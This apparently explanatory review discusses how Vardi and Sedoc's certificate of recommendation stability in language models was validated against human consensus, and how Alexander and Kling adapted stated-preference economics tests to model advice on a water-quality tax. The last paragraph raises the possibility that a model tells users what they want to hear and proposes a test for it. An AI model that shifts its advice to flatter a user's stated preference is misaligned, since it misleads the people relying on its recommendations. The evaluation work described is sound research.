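The correlation between category and consensus was significant for six of the seven models. It also held among questions on the same topic, so differences between topics do not explain it. It weakened by only 4% to 12% when Vardi and Sedoc accounted for how long people took to respond, so difficulty does not seem to explain it either.

The categories and stated confidence together predicted consensus better than stated confidence alone for all seven models, and the improvement was significant for five. When asked whether a musician should prefer to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 tickets for a 1,000-seat venue, GPT-5.4 mini and Llama 3.3 70B stated 100% confidence in their recommendations, but both reversed them when asked again and when the wording changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 stated only 45% confidence in its recommendation on whether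 Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, yet that recommendation was rated Strong Warrant.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the best Claude and GPT models in the study, a single stated confidence number predicted consensus slightly better than the certificate did, although the certificate takes about 30 more questions. Adding the certificate to stated confidence raised the share of variation explained only from 31% to 35% for Sonnet and from 20% to 23% for Sol, and the gain for Sol was not significant.

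For Sonnet and Sol, the reversal rate on repetition had a correlation of less than 0.1 with consensus, while the reversal rate on equivalent wordings had a correlation of 0.46 for Sonnet and 0.30 for Sol. Adding equivalent wordings to repetition significantly improved predictions of consensus for six of the seven models, and adding narrower contexts gave a further significant improvement for four. Wider and related contexts added at most three percentage points of explained variation, and this gain was not significant for any model.

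Vardi and Sedoc explain that tier 3 can only separate Basic from Strong Warrant, and that at most 14 of a model's 100 recommendations were Basic. The test therefore had little chance of detecting a contribution from tier 3. Still, the consensus data give little reason to treat Strong Warrant as better than Basic. The known-groups test provides stronger evidence, since every model except GPT-4.1 nano had a higher average for the Strong group.

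The results also depend on who writes the altered questions. When GPT-5.4 mini wrote them from revised instructions, the correlation with consensus was still significant for all six models tested, ranging from 0.28 to 0.44. But it was lower than before for all five models included in both tests. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it fell from 0.56 to 0.38.

### From a stable recommendation to a supported one

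A safe belief stays true when circumstances change, but the certificate shows only that a model's recommendation stays the same. That stability is evidence of support only if support causes it.

Human consensus can't settle whether the certificate is valid, because people can agree on something false or disagree about something well established. One of the 100 questions asked whether coal or solar has the greater environmental impact for the same amount of energy. People split 14 to 8, although coal is clearly worse. Five of the seven models got Basic Warrant on this question and two got Conditional Warrant. The split among people counts against the certificate, even though the models' stability may well have been justified. The researchers chose questions without a readily verifiable answer, but this question has one, and so does the question of whether a motorcycle or a train is safer.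 Questions like these would allow a direct test of the certificate against facts.

People's confidence also follows popular opinion. Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, found that people answering general-knowledge questions were more confident when they chose the answer most people gave, whether or not it was right. Koriat (2011) found the same pattern in visual judgements. A correlation with consensus therefore can't show whether the certificate reflects good grounds or common belief.

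A shared prejudice can pass every tier. Suppose most people believe, without evidence, that graduates of famous universities make better managers, and most of a model's training texts reflect this belief. The model may recommend such a graduate in every repetition, wording and industry, so the recommendation gets Strong Warrant. People then agree with it, which counts as a success in the validation. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) explains that training texts contain too many majority views and stereotypes, which can push a model's scores in the same direction every time, making them reliable but not valid.

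Vardi and Sedoc accept that more repetition can't correct a systematic error. They suggest testing a model on varied recommendations before relying on it, to find out whether it is "stubborn", meaning that it gets Strong Warrant on nearly everything. GPT-5.6 Sol is evidently not stubborn, since its average for the No Warrant group was only 0.3. But a model can pass this check and still be prejudiced about universities. A more demanding test would use questions that most people are known to get wrong and check whether the popular wrong answers get high categories.

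An imperfect criterion can still be a useful start. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer, which people first accepted because it roughly agreed with how warm things felt. They later trusted it over their own sense of warmth because its readings also fitted other facts, such as the constant melting points of materials. The certificate has so far roughly agreed with people's opinions and experts' expectations, but it still needs other kinds of evidence.

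The number of questions also limits the certificate. If a recommendation should reverse in 10% of reasonable narrower contexts, there is a 43% chance that eight contexts chosen at random will include none where it should reverse. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that such gaps make warrant look stronger than it is, and suggest that experts and users add contexts that matter for the decision.

Random variation can make warrant look weaker than it is. A model that answers "laptop" 95% of the time has a 40% chance of answering "tablet" at least once in ten repetitions, and a single reversal is enough for No Warrant. The certificate also records the number of reversals in each tier, so a user can distinguish one reversal in ten from five in ten.

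Warrant is meant to be a property of the recommendation, yet on the same 100 questions Llama 3.1 8B got No Warrant 81 times and GPT-5.6 Sol only 25 times. Vardi and Sedoc reply that only the certificate depends on the model, and that more capable models may measure warrant more accurately. In the known-groups test, exact matches with the experts rose from 30% for GPT-4.1 nano to 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The study can't show whether this is because better models make fewer random errors or have better judgement. Either way, a low category from a weak model may reflect the model more than the recommendation.

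### Tests from stated-preference economics

Alexander and Kling propose borrowing tests from economists who study the value of things that nobody sells, such as cleaner rivers. These economists ask people whether they would vote for a policy at a certain cost. The economists can't check the answers against a market price, so they check whether the answers change as economic theory predicts.

The researchers adapted a published survey on water quality and gave it to six models. Each model advised a household of four on whether to vote for an improvement that would raise its taxes by $20 to $3,000 a year for five years. The role of adviser makes the test stricter, because an adviser who recommends paying less for a larger benefit than for a smaller one has made a mistake, while a person who answers that way for themselves may just be confused or inattentive.

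| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Support falls as the tax rises | At $3,000 and an income of $75,000, Claude Sonnet 5 voted yes 0% of the time, GPT-5.6 Terra 8%, GPT-4o mini 87% and Claude Haiku 4.5 100% |
| Improving a whole region is worth at least as much as improving the local river basin inside it | Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every scored comparison; Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o together failed five of eight |
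| Richer households are willing to pay at least as much | No violation in 69 scored comparisons |

Some of the passes mean little, because many votes were still mostly "yes" at $3,000, the highest tax in the test.

The certificate checks whether recommendations stay the same, while these tests also check whether they change when they should. Haiku's "yes" at every price could pass all four tiers if it also survived changes of wording and context, but it fails the test of rising price. An evaluator could add such questions to the certificate, for example by raising the laptop's price step by step. If the model still recommends the laptop at $20,000, the stability of its recommendation is not evidence that it weighs the two options.

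Alexander and Kling also looked for convergent evidence by asking four of the models for the highest tax they would recommend. Haiku's median answers were between $575 and $1,650 for a household with an income of $100,000, although it had voted for a $3,000 tax every time at an income of $75,000. Its answers were 2.8 times as high when it was allowed to reason before naming a figure.

The two newest models did best on the predictions from theory, but the values implied by their votes were about four times the human average for Sonnet 5 and six times for Terra. This gap can't show which values are wrong, since there is no known right answer for the human values either. Alexander and Kling conclude that passing their tests shows coherence and not correctness. A model could pass by using a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income that shrinks with distance from home. A prejudiced model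 could also pass if it still responds to cost in the right direction.

Alexander and Kling's framework also includes the question of whether the set-up rewards a model for telling users what they want to hear. The certificate's tiers don't cover this, and Alexander and Kling did not test it. An outsider could test it by adding "I'm leaning towards a tablet" to the original question. If the model then stops recommending the laptop, its original recommendation depended partly on the user not having stated a preference.
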